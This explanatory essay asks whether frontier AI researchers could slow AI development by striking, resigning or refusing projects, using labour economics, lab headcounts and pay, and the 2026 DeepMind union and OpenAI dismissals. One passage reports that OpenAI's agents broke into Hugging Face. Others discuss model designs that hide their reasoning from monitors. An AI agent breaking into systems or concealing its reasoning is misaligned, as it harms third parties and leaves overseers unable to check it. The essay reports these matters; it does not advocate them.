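# Could a collective refusal by AI researchers slow frontier AI development?

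## What is a collective refusal, and when is the threat credible?

A collective refusal is an agreed stoppage by many of the researchers who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It would involve a handful of employers, known as frontier labs, that train AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Most lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, as well as DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Some people who work at these companies believe AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe. In 2026, some of them and their outside supporters began discussing a joint stoppage to slow it down. Whether that would succeed depends on how hard these workers are to replace, which depends on the work they do.

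### How a lab builds a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers automatically, in two main stages. In pre-training, the network repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text, code and images, and the training software adjusts the numbers slightly after each round to improve the next predictions. One such run can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug or solving a maths problem, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

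Both stages use compute, the computing power needed to train models and run experiments. Outsiders seldom see the experiments. Before a lab commits its chips to a large training run, researchers use small models to test ideas such as a different network design, a different mix of data or a new scoring method. Many ideas fail, and the ones that work go into the recipe for the next large model.

Researchers and engineers choose and clean the data, design the network, write the software that synchronizes thousands of chips, monitor long training runs for faults, and build the tasks and checkers for reinforcement learning. They also decide which experiments get scarce compute and interpret the results. Much of this work relies on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and do not write down.

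If all AI researchers stopped work at once, models already on sale would keep running for as long as somebody maintained the servers, and a pre-training run in progress would continue until something broke. New experiments would stop, and so would improvements to the next training recipe, but the public would notice only months later, when a model came out late or weaker than it should have been. A stoppage of research alone would therefore hurt a company slowly, and the company may hope to outwait it. A stoppage that included maintenance would hurt sooner. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026, had maintenance in mind when she told Ariella Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, that the companies "cannot afford strikes".

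### Forms of refusal

In an ordinary strike, staff stop all work but intend to return. The company loses both maintenance and research, and it knows who is striking and what they want.

A research strike is narrower: staff stay employed but withhold work that would substantially improve the company's models. The idea comes from Google DeepMind employees in Britain. *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* (Garrison Lovely, May 2026) reproduces the Guardian's account, in which strikers avoid detection by still making minor updates. Concealment protects the strikers, keeps them paid and leaves managers unsure which work to reassign, since a deliberately slow month of research looks much like an unlucky one. But participants cannot easily check that their colleagues are also holding back, and a company that does not know about a strike cannot make concessions to end it.

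Threatening mass resignation can be more effective than carrying it out. Resignation permanently deprives a company of the researchers and their tacit knowledge, but it also ends their leverage, since they have nothing further to withhold and the company can fill their posts. Some may also take the same skills to a rival.

Staff can also refuse a single project. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagined such a case in November 2026. OpenAI's managers order a switch to a "looped" design, in which the network passes its working through the same layers repeatedly, making its reasoning harder to monitor, and the researchers decline to build it. Refusers give up the least this way, since they continue all their other work. But managers can move willing colleagues onto the project, so the refusal works only if nearly everyone who could do the job declines.

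These forms overlap. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge that would bind signatories only once enough peers at every lab had signed. It counts taking a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walking out, and coming to work but doing only safety work as ways of stepping away.

### Two ways for the threat to fail

A threat of refusal can be empty because the staff would not go through with it, or because it would do little damage if they did. People who ask whether a threat is credible usually mean the first, and there are good reasons to doubt that staff would go through with it. Those who walk out may lose their jobs, and some lack the savings to go without pay. Researchers on H-1B visas in the United States have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing the old one, and the pledge proposal cites a count in which about two thirds of the top AI talent in the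 country was educated abroad. Researchers at Chinese labs may face closer attention from their government.

A simple inequality shows how resolve and damage combine. A company has reason to concede when

C < p × H

where C is what the demand would cost it, p is the chance that staff carry out the threat, and H is the harm if they do. A company that puts the chance at one half and the harm at $2 billion should give up anything worth less than $1 billion to avoid the stoppage. If H is close to zero, no amount of resolve will win a concession.

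H also matters because a refusal meant to slow AI can work without the company conceding, since the work left undone is itself the slowdown. Whether researchers could slow frontier development therefore depends on H, the amount of progress that would be lost if many of them actually stopped. H affects their resolve as well, since few people will risk a career on a refusal they expect to achieve nothing.

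### "Someone else will do it"

The most common argument against refusing is that a lab that wants the work done can pay someone else to do it. On this view, a researcher who refuses loses her salary without slowing the work, so she may as well stay and perhaps do some good from inside.

When one researcher leaves, the lab often loses little more than the difference between her and the next best person, plus some weeks of handover. But this holds only if the next best person is available, and in a collective refusal that person has stopped too. Suppose a lab has twenty engineers who can keep a very large training run going and needs twelve of them. Any one of them could leave without stopping the run, but if nine leave, the remaining eleven cannot do it.

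The argument applies again if people or systems outside the group can do the work. Leakage is the part of the refused work that gets done anyway, by replacements inside the lab, AI systems, or other labs. If a refusal removes 10% of a lab's research and 70% of that leaks back, the lab loses 3% of its research.

Managers can replace researchers who refuse by reassigning colleagues or hiring. Everyone Steinhorn interviewed thought DeepMind's London researchers were hard to replace. She adds that models change so quickly that a newcomer's training may be out of date by the time it ends, and that DeepMind has made no layoffs for years. Her interviewees were union supporters, who benefit if the company believes its researchers are hard to replace. The lack of layoffs is better evidence, but it shows only that DeepMind wants to keep its staff, not how it would manage without them.

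**AI systems** that can write code and run experiments could do some of the refusers' work, and more of it over time. Alexander thinks AI could begin to make researchers obsolete as early as 2027. Lovely reported talk of fully automated AI research within 2026 but expected it to take longer. Either way, the researchers' leverage is temporary, which is why both urge staff to think about using it soon.

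A lab whose staff don't join the refusal can continue the same research. Lovely considers whether OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, would simply pick up a military contract that Google dropped. He answers that their workers have leverage too and that examples spread, but this holds only if the refusal does spread. To make sure it does, Alexander suggests a pact in which organised staff at OpenAI and Anthropic each promise to strike if their own employer builds the looped design. He grants that Meta or DeepSeek could still build it, and puts some of his hope in the pact becoming an industry standard or a starting point for governments.

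How much the other labs matter depends on the lead, which is the time between one lab's best model and an equally capable model from another lab. A common measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining each model's results on many standard tests into a single score. The lead is the number of months between the dates when two labs first reached the same score. Dividing the gap between their current scores by the yearly rise in the top score gives a rougher figure. A commenter on the pledge proposal used a similar method in the spring of 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 160, Meta's Muse Spark 155 and xAI's Grok 4.20 154, and the top score was rising by 13.6 points a year. At that rate, a gap of five or six points is four to five months' progress. The commenter estimated two to five months and inferred that a year's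 pause would need xAI's staff to join. Newer models have since changed the ranking.

If the leading lab stops entirely and a rival four months behind keeps its pace, the rival reaches the leader's level in four months and continues from there. The refusal therefore delays the frontier by four months, even if it lasts longer.

If researchers who refuse to work for one company move to other labs, the loss is disastrous for that company, which makes a refusal more frightening to it. But the refusal is then less useful for slowing AI as a whole. A threat could be strong enough to win a concession from Google and still barely change when someone builds a given model.

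### What the disagreement is about

Alexander is the most confident about researchers' power. He calls good AI researchers "nearly irreplaceable", values them at tens of millions of dollars each, and expects a company to negotiate if a dozen of the best threaten to quit. Their pay is good evidence that labs want them badly, but weaker evidence that losing them would slow progress. A lab that hires a top researcher from a competitor also weakens that competitor, and will pay for both effects, so the pay can far exceed what the whole field would lose if that person stopped working.

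Lovely also calls researchers irreplaceable for now, but expects less to come of it. In his view, staff can do much to sway a company's decision on a single Pentagon deal. He does not expect them to turn the companies away from their central aim, which he takes to be AI that replaces human labour. In the inequality, C is small for a single contract and very large for the central aim, so the same stoppage might succeed over a contract and fail to change the aim.

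Sceptics reply that progress depends more on compute than on people. The commenter who compared the index scores described the worst case for any pledge, in which capability grows mainly with model size, data quality and the amount of training, so a lab that kept its chips would still advance after losing many researchers. The proposal's author answered that labs still need their researchers and that a walkout would slow them, but agreed that the window may be closing. Neither offered a measurement. Economists would treat this as a question about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input, such as compute, can replace another, such as researchers. The lower it is, the weaker the sceptics' case, because a lab's chips would sit idle without researchers to use them.

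### The DeepMind dispute

A dispute over military use of Google's AI brought the research strike into public discussion. In February 2025 Alphabet, Google's parent company, dropped a pledge not to use AI for purposes such as weapons development. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its models for classified work, despite protests from more than 600 employees. Within weeks, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at Google DeepMind in London voted 98% in favour of seeking union recognition, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. They wanted the Israeli and US militaries to stop using Google's AI, the weapons and surveillance pledge restored, an independent ethics body, and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Staff were also considering protests and research strikes.

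Only CWU members among DeepMind's UK employees voted, so the 98% measures agreement among people who had already joined the union. Many accounts, including Lovely's, said DeepMind's UK employees had voted to unionise, but a company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that no such vote had taken place.

DeepMind declined to recognise the union voluntarily that month and offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) and the union's statement, CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic called for a collective slowdown, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*. Several researchers, including Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, resigned publicly,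 and safety-minded staff argued over whether to quit or to stay and organise.

After the DeepMind talks went badly, the CWU and a second union, Unite, applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the state body that rules on union recognition, to trigger a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report, gives the number of eligible staff as about 1,000, in product-focused roles; Steinhorn gives 1,200. As of 1 December, the vote had not taken place.

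A win in the union ballot would be only limited evidence that researchers could carry out an effective strike. Since April 2026 a union has needed only a simple majority of the votes cast, under rules the British government set out in *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*. The organisers hope that more than half of the 1,200 will vote and that most of those will vote yes, which would take just over 300 people. Voting for a union commits nobody to stop work. Each vote also counts equally, whereas the harm from a research strike depends on effective labour, meaning research staff weighted by what they contribute. Three hundred people would therefore pose a greater threat if they included the dozen Alexander has in mind. DeepMind also argues that a recognised union could bargain over hours and holiday pay but would have no say in which contracts the company takes.

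No strike seems to have followed. A concealed research strike would leave little for reporters to find, so the lack of reports is weak evidence, but the organisers' own words also suggest that there was none. "We should have gone on strike this year," Liguori said at the end of October, in an interview that HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* describes. She had stopped work herself in April, using sick leave and holiday, the day after Google announced the Pentagon contract. In Steinhorn's article of 1 December, she still said the staff had "a lot of leverage" but added that she was not saying a strike was close.

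## How scarce are the people who build frontier models?

The harm from a refusal depends first on how many people can do the refused work. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a January 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist, reports one of the lowest estimates, about a hundred people worldwide. The author heard this number from "an accomplished AI technologist", but does not name this person or say when they spoke. By then, the author thought the number had grown as more people took up AI research and companies released open models, though very few could yet push the frontier further.

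It is also unclear what the hundred can do, since nobody makes a frontier model alone. The technologist may have meant people who have directed a whole training run, which involves choosing the network design and the mix of data, planning the use of the chips, and deciding what to do when the run goes wrong. A hundred is plausible for that group, because only a few companies attempt such runs and each attempts only a few. But the group who could direct a run after some months of learning must be much larger, since it includes most people who have worked on parts of one.

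The two readings lead to very different forecasts. If only a hundred people could ever do the job, and six labs employed them, each lab would have about seventeen, and a small group of friends could stop its next model by refusing to work on it. If the hundred are only the people who have already done the job, a refusal would delay the model until their deputies learned how to do it.

### Headcounts

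Labs seldom publish how many researchers they employ. The firmest recent figure is for Anthropic, which filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 and had to disclose its headcount. It had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Both totals include non-research staff, such as salespeople and lawyers.

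The only industry-wide figure is a guess by Jasmine Wang, then a programme manager on OpenAI's safety team. She estimated in a post that the 1,386 signers of the July letter calling for a slowdown were 8–10% of all frontier lab employees (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). That implies a total of about 14,000 to 17,000 people. Anthropic would then employ about a third of them, which seems too large a share for one of at least five large companies, so the true total is probably higher.

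A hundred people would be less than 1% of such a workforce. The estimate could still be right, because most employees do not direct training runs. But in a workforce that large, many people work close to those who do, and some of them could take over.

The labs' growth rates are more informative than their total headcounts. At least four in five of Anthropic's employees in September 2026 had joined after 2024. The Information, a technology news site, reported that in 2023 OpenAI grew from 375 people in February to 770 later in the year, and Anthropic from 85 to 300. Both companies' models improved greatly throughout, so a lab can take in many newcomers and still make progress. But those newcomers had experienced colleagues to learn from. In a collective refusal, a lab would lose those colleagues' teaching as well as their work, and these figures don't show how quickly newcomers would learn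 without it.

### What researchers' pay shows

Pay is the most commonly cited evidence that researchers are scarce, and reported figures have risen quickly. The Brookings commentary put packages for standout researchers at $5 million or more a year. After the hiring contest of 2025, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the most elite, and Lovely wrote in May 2026 of billion-dollar packages. None of the three cites a company's accounts, and the figures are hard to compare because a package may cover several years and consist mainly of shares whose value can fall.

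Anthropic's filing shows that the company had yet to charge $23.7 billion of employee share awards as an expense, over a weighted average of about 2.1 years. Divided equally among 5,300 people, that is about $4.5 million each, or slightly over $2 million a year. The filing doesn't show the actual distribution, which must be very uneven. An average that high makes multi-million-dollar packages for the most wanted researchers easy to believe, but it neither confirms nor rules out the largest reported offers.

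The value of the stock options in the filing is weaker evidence of scarcity. Employees and others held options worth $98.2 billion in June 2026, with an average exercise price of $2.89 a share, whereas investors had paid almost $26 a share in April. Most of that gain reflects the company's growth after it granted the options, so an early office manager would have profited in the same way as an early researcher. High pay also follows from high revenue, because a company that earns a lot per employee can afford to overpay. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee was $6.6 million over twelve months, up from $1.4 million a year earlier.

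Even an accurate record of the largest offers would not measure what the field would lose in a refusal. Suppose two equally good labs share a market worth $10 billion a year, and one researcher adds two percentage points to the share of whichever lab employs her. If she moves to the other lab, her old lab's share falls from 52% to 48%. That costs it $400 million a year, so it should be willing to pay up to that amount to keep her.

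Now suppose each lab has one such researcher and both stop work. The market goes back to an even split, but the field loses whatever the two would have discovered. That might be a day of progress or a month, and we can't infer which from the $400 million.

Pay can also understate the harm a lab would suffer if many researchers left together. A salary reflects what one more researcher adds while all the others remain at work. But a lab that could easily spare any one of its engineers may be unable to spare a hundred at once, and losing them can do far more than a hundred times the harm of losing one.

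Very large pay offers are good evidence of how much a refusal at a single company would matter, because rivals would gain what that company lost, but poor evidence of the effect of a refusal at every lab. The offers do show that labs cannot quickly find equally good people, since a lab that could train a graduate to the same level in a month would have little reason to pay so much for a rival's expert. But they don't show whether finding or training replacements would take six months or five years.

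### Where the scarcity comes from

Much of the shortage exists because managing large training runs is hard to learn. Small experiments do not prepare an engineer for a run on tens of thousands of chips. During such a run, chips fail, data moves between them too slowly, or the model's error rate suddenly jumps. Someone has to decide whether to wait, go back to an earlier saved copy or change a setting, and a wrong decision wastes days of very expensive computing. People learn to make these decisions mostly by seeing similar problems. Each lab does few runs of this size, so the experience accumulates slowly and stays with the people who worked on them.

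Access to compute limits who can get that experience. Training a single model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, as the Brookings commentary points out, which is more than a university can spend on teaching. The number of people who know how to run a very large cluster of chips therefore depends on how many companies own one. The need for compute also keeps experts at those companies. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* lists access to computing power among the things top researchers say they want from an employer, along with influence over what the company builds.

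Secrecy adds to the shortage. The Information reported in June 2026 that frontier companies were publishing less of their research. That autumn, Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, almost the same access as an employee, but it excluded model architectures, the designs of the networks. An outsider can learn many of the methods that worked from published papers but few of those that a lab tried and abandoned, so she has to repeat the failures.

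### What erodes it

Open models return some of this knowledge to the public. Most companies that release a model openly publish only its weights, the adjustable numbers set in training. Anyone can then run and modify the model, but the weights do not show how to make another. Swiss public institutions have gone further with Apertus, a language model whose data and development process are also public. Schneier on Security's *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* describes it with approval and notes that its builders did not intend it to compete with the frontier labs. A student can learn from this complete example how to build a large language model, but the companies keep the most valuable knowledge, which is how to build a better one than anybody has.

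Staff change jobs often and take their know-how with them. In 2026, the prominent Google researchers Noam Shazeer and John Jumper left, Shazeer for OpenAI and Jumper for Anthropic. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI. Axios also reports that departures interrupt projects that depend on teams staying together.

When a researcher changes labs, the new employer gains someone who has seen how a rival works, so a method seldom stays with one company for long. But hiring from a rival adds nobody to the field, so it would help a company hit by a refusal only if the rival's staff were still willing to work.

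New graduates add to the field slowly because a doctorate takes years. But a lab doesn't have to draw on the established circle of experts. In *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) found that more than half of the researchers at the Chinese lab DeepSeek had never left China to study or work.

### How long a newcomer needs

xAI's history gives a rough measure of how long it takes to assemble the necessary people from nothing. Elon Musk founded the company in March 2023 and presented it that July with eleven co-founders, several of whom had worked at DeepMind, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. Its first model, released in November 2023, was clearly behind OpenAI's GPT-4. In February 2025 it released Grok 3, which went to the top of a widely followed public ranking based on users' votes. The company had needed 23 months to get from its founding to the neighbourhood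 of the frontier, and in the meantime it had built one of the largest chip clusters in the world. It has not pulled ahead since. By the index scores from the spring of 2026, its best model was about five months behind OpenAI's.

Two years is a long time in this field, so xAI's record is some evidence that the know-how is hard to acquire. But it also shows that a lab needs only a small core of experienced people. If 80 of the supposed hundred joined a refusal, the remaining 20 would still outnumber xAI's founding team, and with enough money and chips they could teach others.

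A company whose staff refused would probably recover faster than xAI started, because it would keep its chips, software, existing models and the employees who did not join the refusal. But it would have a harder time hiring. xAI could recruit from every other lab while it grew, and none of the people it approached had promised to stay away from the work. The 23 months therefore measure how fast a new lab can gather experts in an ordinary market, and are only a starting point for estimating how long it would take when many of them are on strike.

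### Would a company dare dismiss them?

Advocates of a refusal often rely on the idea that scarcity should protect researchers from being fired. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* that a company would hesitate to fire dozens of good researchers at once and that firing strikers would be a public relations disaster. He admits in a footnote that a company may fill strikers' posts while they are out, but thinks frontier researchers are too hard to replace in large numbers for this to matter much.

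An older case also counts against him. Lovely recalls that in 2024 Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government. But Lovely does not describe them as AI researchers, and Google could presumably replace them. OpenAI's dismissals in the autumn of 2026 come closer to a test.

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed Wang and two safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had argued inside the company for keeping its models easy to monitor. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff can read it for signs of misbehaviour. Balesni had been promoting an agreement among companies not to build models that would hide this reasoning.

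The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, reprinted in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September The Information published a story about a secret technique in Astra, OpenAI's newest model, that was said to make the model reveal less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security officers suspected the three of passing information about model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some had been using disappearing messages with him on Signal. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

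OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders said the breach went beyond anything in the researchers' own letter about their dismissal. They also denied that OpenAI has ever fired anyone for raising concerns. The company has not said what the breach was.

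The three deny leaking anything, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the story. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR while METR investigated the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. He says managers told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni says they told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang's stated offence was opening an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting work and had asked the company to remove it. All three suspect that their safety advocacy was the real reason. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right while OpenAI keeps its findings private.

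On either account, the dismissals disprove the simplest version of the claim. OpenAI was willing to lose three well-known employees on the same day and accept the bad publicity, when Congress and the press were already examining its safety record. It had also fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak that he disputed, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

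These dismissals are much weaker evidence about a mass refusal. Three people are a tiny part of the company, and their work was to make its models safer and easier to check. Losing them may have made those models more dangerous, but it probably didn't delay the next one. Losing the engineers who keep a training run going would have set the company back much more. The company also said it dismissed the three for a breach of confidence, and nobody has claimed that they withheld any work. Because its designs are so valuable, a lab may be willing to dismiss a valuable person it believes is leaking, but unwilling to dismiss the same person for refusing a project.

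The closest precedent for a collective refusal at a frontier lab came in November 2023, when OpenAI employees threatened to leave en masse after the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He was back within days. But reinstating a popular chief executive was a small concession for the company, and important investors wanted it too. The episode shows that the staff could frighten the board, but not that they could make the company give up a model.

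The dismissals may have done more to weaken the resolve of those who remained. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable, since employees who lose their jobs usually forfeit shares they have not yet earned. At Anthropic, the options that staff could not yet exercise were worth $48 billion in June.

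OpenAI tried to reassure its staff. A research leader's memo said the company strongly agreed with the three fired employees' recommendations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, and OpenAI repeated publicly that it would bring in outside safety assessors. This fits Wiblin's view, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, that labs fear their employees will come to see them as the bad guys and become harder to keep and recruit. But agreeing with a letter commits a company to little, and the three did not get their jobs back.

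## How much would progress slow if part of the staff stopped?

A lab whose researchers stop work loses part of one input, labour, and keeps the other, compute. Economists have a standard formula for how far output falls in that situation:

speed = (a × L^r + (1 − a) × K^r)^(1/r)

Speed is how fast a lab finds improvements to its models, relative to its pace before the stoppage. L is the effective labour still at work, and K is the compute available for research. Both equal 1 before anyone stops, so if 30% of effective labour stops, L is 0.7. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much the research depends on labour, and 1 − a is the weight of compute. The exponent r controls how well one input makes up for the other. This exponent is easier to interpret through the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r).

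At an elasticity of 0, labour and compute work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries, and a lab that loses 30% of its labour loses 30% of its speed. At the other extreme, they are perfect substitutes, and each lost researcher slows the lab by the same amount however few remain. At an elasticity of 1, between these extremes, the formula simplifies to L^a × K^(1−a), and each departure slows the lab more than the one before. The numbers that follow illustrate how the inputs interact and are not forecasts of any lab's output.

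### A worked case

Suppose a is 0.4 and the lab keeps all its chips, so K stays at 1. If 30% of effective labour stops and the elasticity is 1, speed falls to 0.7^0.4, or about 0.87. In a six-month stoppage the lab does about 5.2 months' worth of research and loses 0.8 months. If 90% stops, speed falls to about 0.40 and the lab loses 3.6 months.

| Elasticity of substitution | 30% of labour stops | 50% stops | 90% stops |
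|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | speed 0.85, 0.9 months lost | 0.71, 1.7 months | 0.22, 4.7 months |
| 1 | 0.87, 0.8 months | 0.76, 1.5 months | 0.40, 3.6 months |
| Perfect substitutes | 0.88, 0.7 months | 0.80, 1.2 months | 0.64, 2.2 months |

When 30% of the labour stops, the three elasticities give losses within about five days of each other. For a small stoppage, the loss is roughly a times the share of labour that stops, whatever the elasticity. Here that is 0.4 × 30%, or 12%. The elasticity determines how quickly the loss grows as labour becomes scarcer, so it has little effect until much of the labour has stopped.

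A refusal by a third of the staff would delay a lab by less than a month in every row of the table, so the dispute over compute and people matters little in that case. A refusal by nine tenths would delay it by about two months or almost five, depending on which side of the dispute is right.

People who join the refusal late also slow the lab more than those who join early. With an elasticity of 1, raising participation from 30% to 40% sets the lab back another 0.3 months, while raising it from 80% to 90% sets it back another 0.8 months.

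### Who stops, and who replaces them

The percentages refer to effective labour, which can differ greatly from headcount. Suppose 30% of the staff contribute half of the effective labour. If they stop, L falls to 0.5, and at an elasticity of 1 the lab loses 1.5 months instead of 0.8. All of the other 70% would have to stop to cause the same delay. An organiser who can recruit only a minority can therefore slow the lab much more by recruiting the staff who contribute most.

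Replacing the staff who stop would reduce the slowdown. If 90% of the labour stops and, from the second month, the company recovers a tenth of its original labour each month by reassigning colleagues and hiring, it will be back to 60% of its original labour by the sixth month. At an elasticity of 1, this reduces the progress lost over six months from 3.6 months to 2.2. At 0.5, the loss falls from 4.7 months to about 2.8.

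The earliest replacements help most. Going from 10% to 20% of the original labour raises speed from 0.40 to 0.53, while going from 50% to 60% raises it only from 0.76 to 0.82. A company facing a near-total refusal would therefore benefit from finding a few competent people in the first weeks, and strikers would lose a lot if a small group went back early. Assuming that a company recovers a tenth of its original labour each month is generous, because most of the field's experienced people may be refusing too.

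### Chips keep arriving

Holding K at 1 is convenient but unrealistic, because labs order chips long before they use them. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing by a factor of four a year. The total number of AI chips is growing by an estimated factor of about 3.3 a year, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether AI systems could speed up AI research enough to sustain the acceleration.

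If a lab's research compute grew 3.3-fold a year, it would have about 1.8 times as much after six months. With 90% of its labour still on strike, its research speed would then be 0.23 times its pre-strike level at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and 0.57 times at an elasticity of 1. If compute and labour were perfect substitutes, it would be 1.13 times, which is faster than before the strike but slower than if nobody had stopped.

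With only 30% of staff on strike, the lab would be progressing between 11% and 37% faster at the end of the six months than at the start, depending on which of the three elasticities is used. Outsiders would see its output grow, though more slowly than they might have expected. To show that their absence matters, strikers would have to compare the lab's progress with what it would have been without the strike, which nobody can observe.

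More chips also improve models directly, without any new ideas, because a lab can use them to train a larger model. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the compute needed for a given level of capability falls. They cite estimates that training compute has grown four to five times a year and algorithmic efficiency about three times. On those figures, research supplies roughly two fifths of the combined growth, calculated from the logarithms of the growth rates. A newer estimate they cite, that efficiency grows tenfold a year, would raise the research share to about three fifths.

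This reduces the effect of a pure research stoppage. If the lab's training runs continue to grow on schedule, losing 3.6 months of research delays capability by 1.5 to 2.2 months. But if the engineers who keep large runs going also stop, the lab loses that growth as well, and the research figure understates the delay.

### What lab spending shows about labour's weight

For a partial refusal, labour's weight in the formula, *a*, matters more than the elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues explain why a lab's accounts give some idea of the size of *a*. Suppose staff take 40% of a research budget and compute takes the rest. Hiring 1% more staff then costs 0.4% of the budget. If those people added less than 0.4% to the lab's research, the lab would do better to buy chips, and if they added more, it should keep hiring. A lab that spends well therefore ends up with labour's share of the budget equal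 to *a*. If the lab spends badly, the share still shows how much weight its managers give to labour.

Epoch AI drew its figures from the detailed accounts that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published when they went public in January 2026. MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research and development compute in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $72 million and $183 million in the first half of that year. Staff therefore accounted for 25% and 28% of combined spending on staff and R&D compute. Both staff figures include people who do no research, so the share spent on researchers is lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite an older estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models.

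Anthropic is closer to the frontier, but its spending on staff is harder to determine. Working from press reports, Epoch AI estimated that the company spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.9 billion on everything other than compute, so staff could have accounted for at most 41% of the total. Anthropic's share prospectus later showed higher spending. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, operating expenses for the year were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. The rest includes a $1.5 billion legal settlement, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*.

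Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 give only a loose upper limit on pay's share of spending on staff and research compute. Revenue and the operating loss together imply total costs of about $17 billion, including $8.95 billion for compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that compute went to training, research and internal use. If all the other costs had been pay, pay would have made up 58% of pay and research compute combined. The true share must be lower, because the other costs also include marketing and the commissions of the cloud companies that resell Anthropic's models.

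Share awards set the lower limit. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports $2.2 billion of stock pay for the half-year, about a quarter of the combined total before counting any salary. Anthropic has also not yet recorded the cost of its restricted stock, which would have added $2.9 billion if the company had completed its listing on 30 June.

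Estimates for OpenAI vary just as much. Epoch AI put staff pay at about $1 billion for August to December 2025. TechSpot reported that some 4,000 workers received an average of about $1.5 million in stock, or about $6 billion in total. If that covers a year, stock alone would have cost about $2.5 billion over the same five months.

A weight (a) of 0.4 fits within these limits, and values from 0.25 to 0.5 are easy to defend. At an elasticity of 1, a lab whose staff stop work for six months loses 0.5 months of research if 30% take part and a is 0.25, or 1.0 month if a is 0.5. If 90% take part for the same period, it loses 2.6 months at the lower value of a and 4.1 at the higher.

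The lower half of that range seems more likely. Anthropic has said that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, according to Tom's Hardware. A company that cannot get enough chips would gain more from an extra chip than the chip costs, so its spending understates how much compute contributes. Pay also overstates what staff contribute, because it includes money a lab offers to keep people from joining rivals, which adds nothing to its research.

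### Can compute replace researchers?

Whether chips can make up for absent people is harder to measure. Whitfill and Wu (2025) published the first estimate in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using the same formula. They studied whether a large increase in AI labour could speed up research if compute stayed fixed, but the elasticity they estimated is also the one that matters when labour falls.

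Whitfill and Wu used changes in prices to estimate how easily labs can substitute computing power for staff. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became far cheaper relative to wages. If labs responded by buying much more compute per employee, compute and staff are probably good substitutes. If compute per employee hardly changed, labs probably need them in fixed proportions. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated it from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

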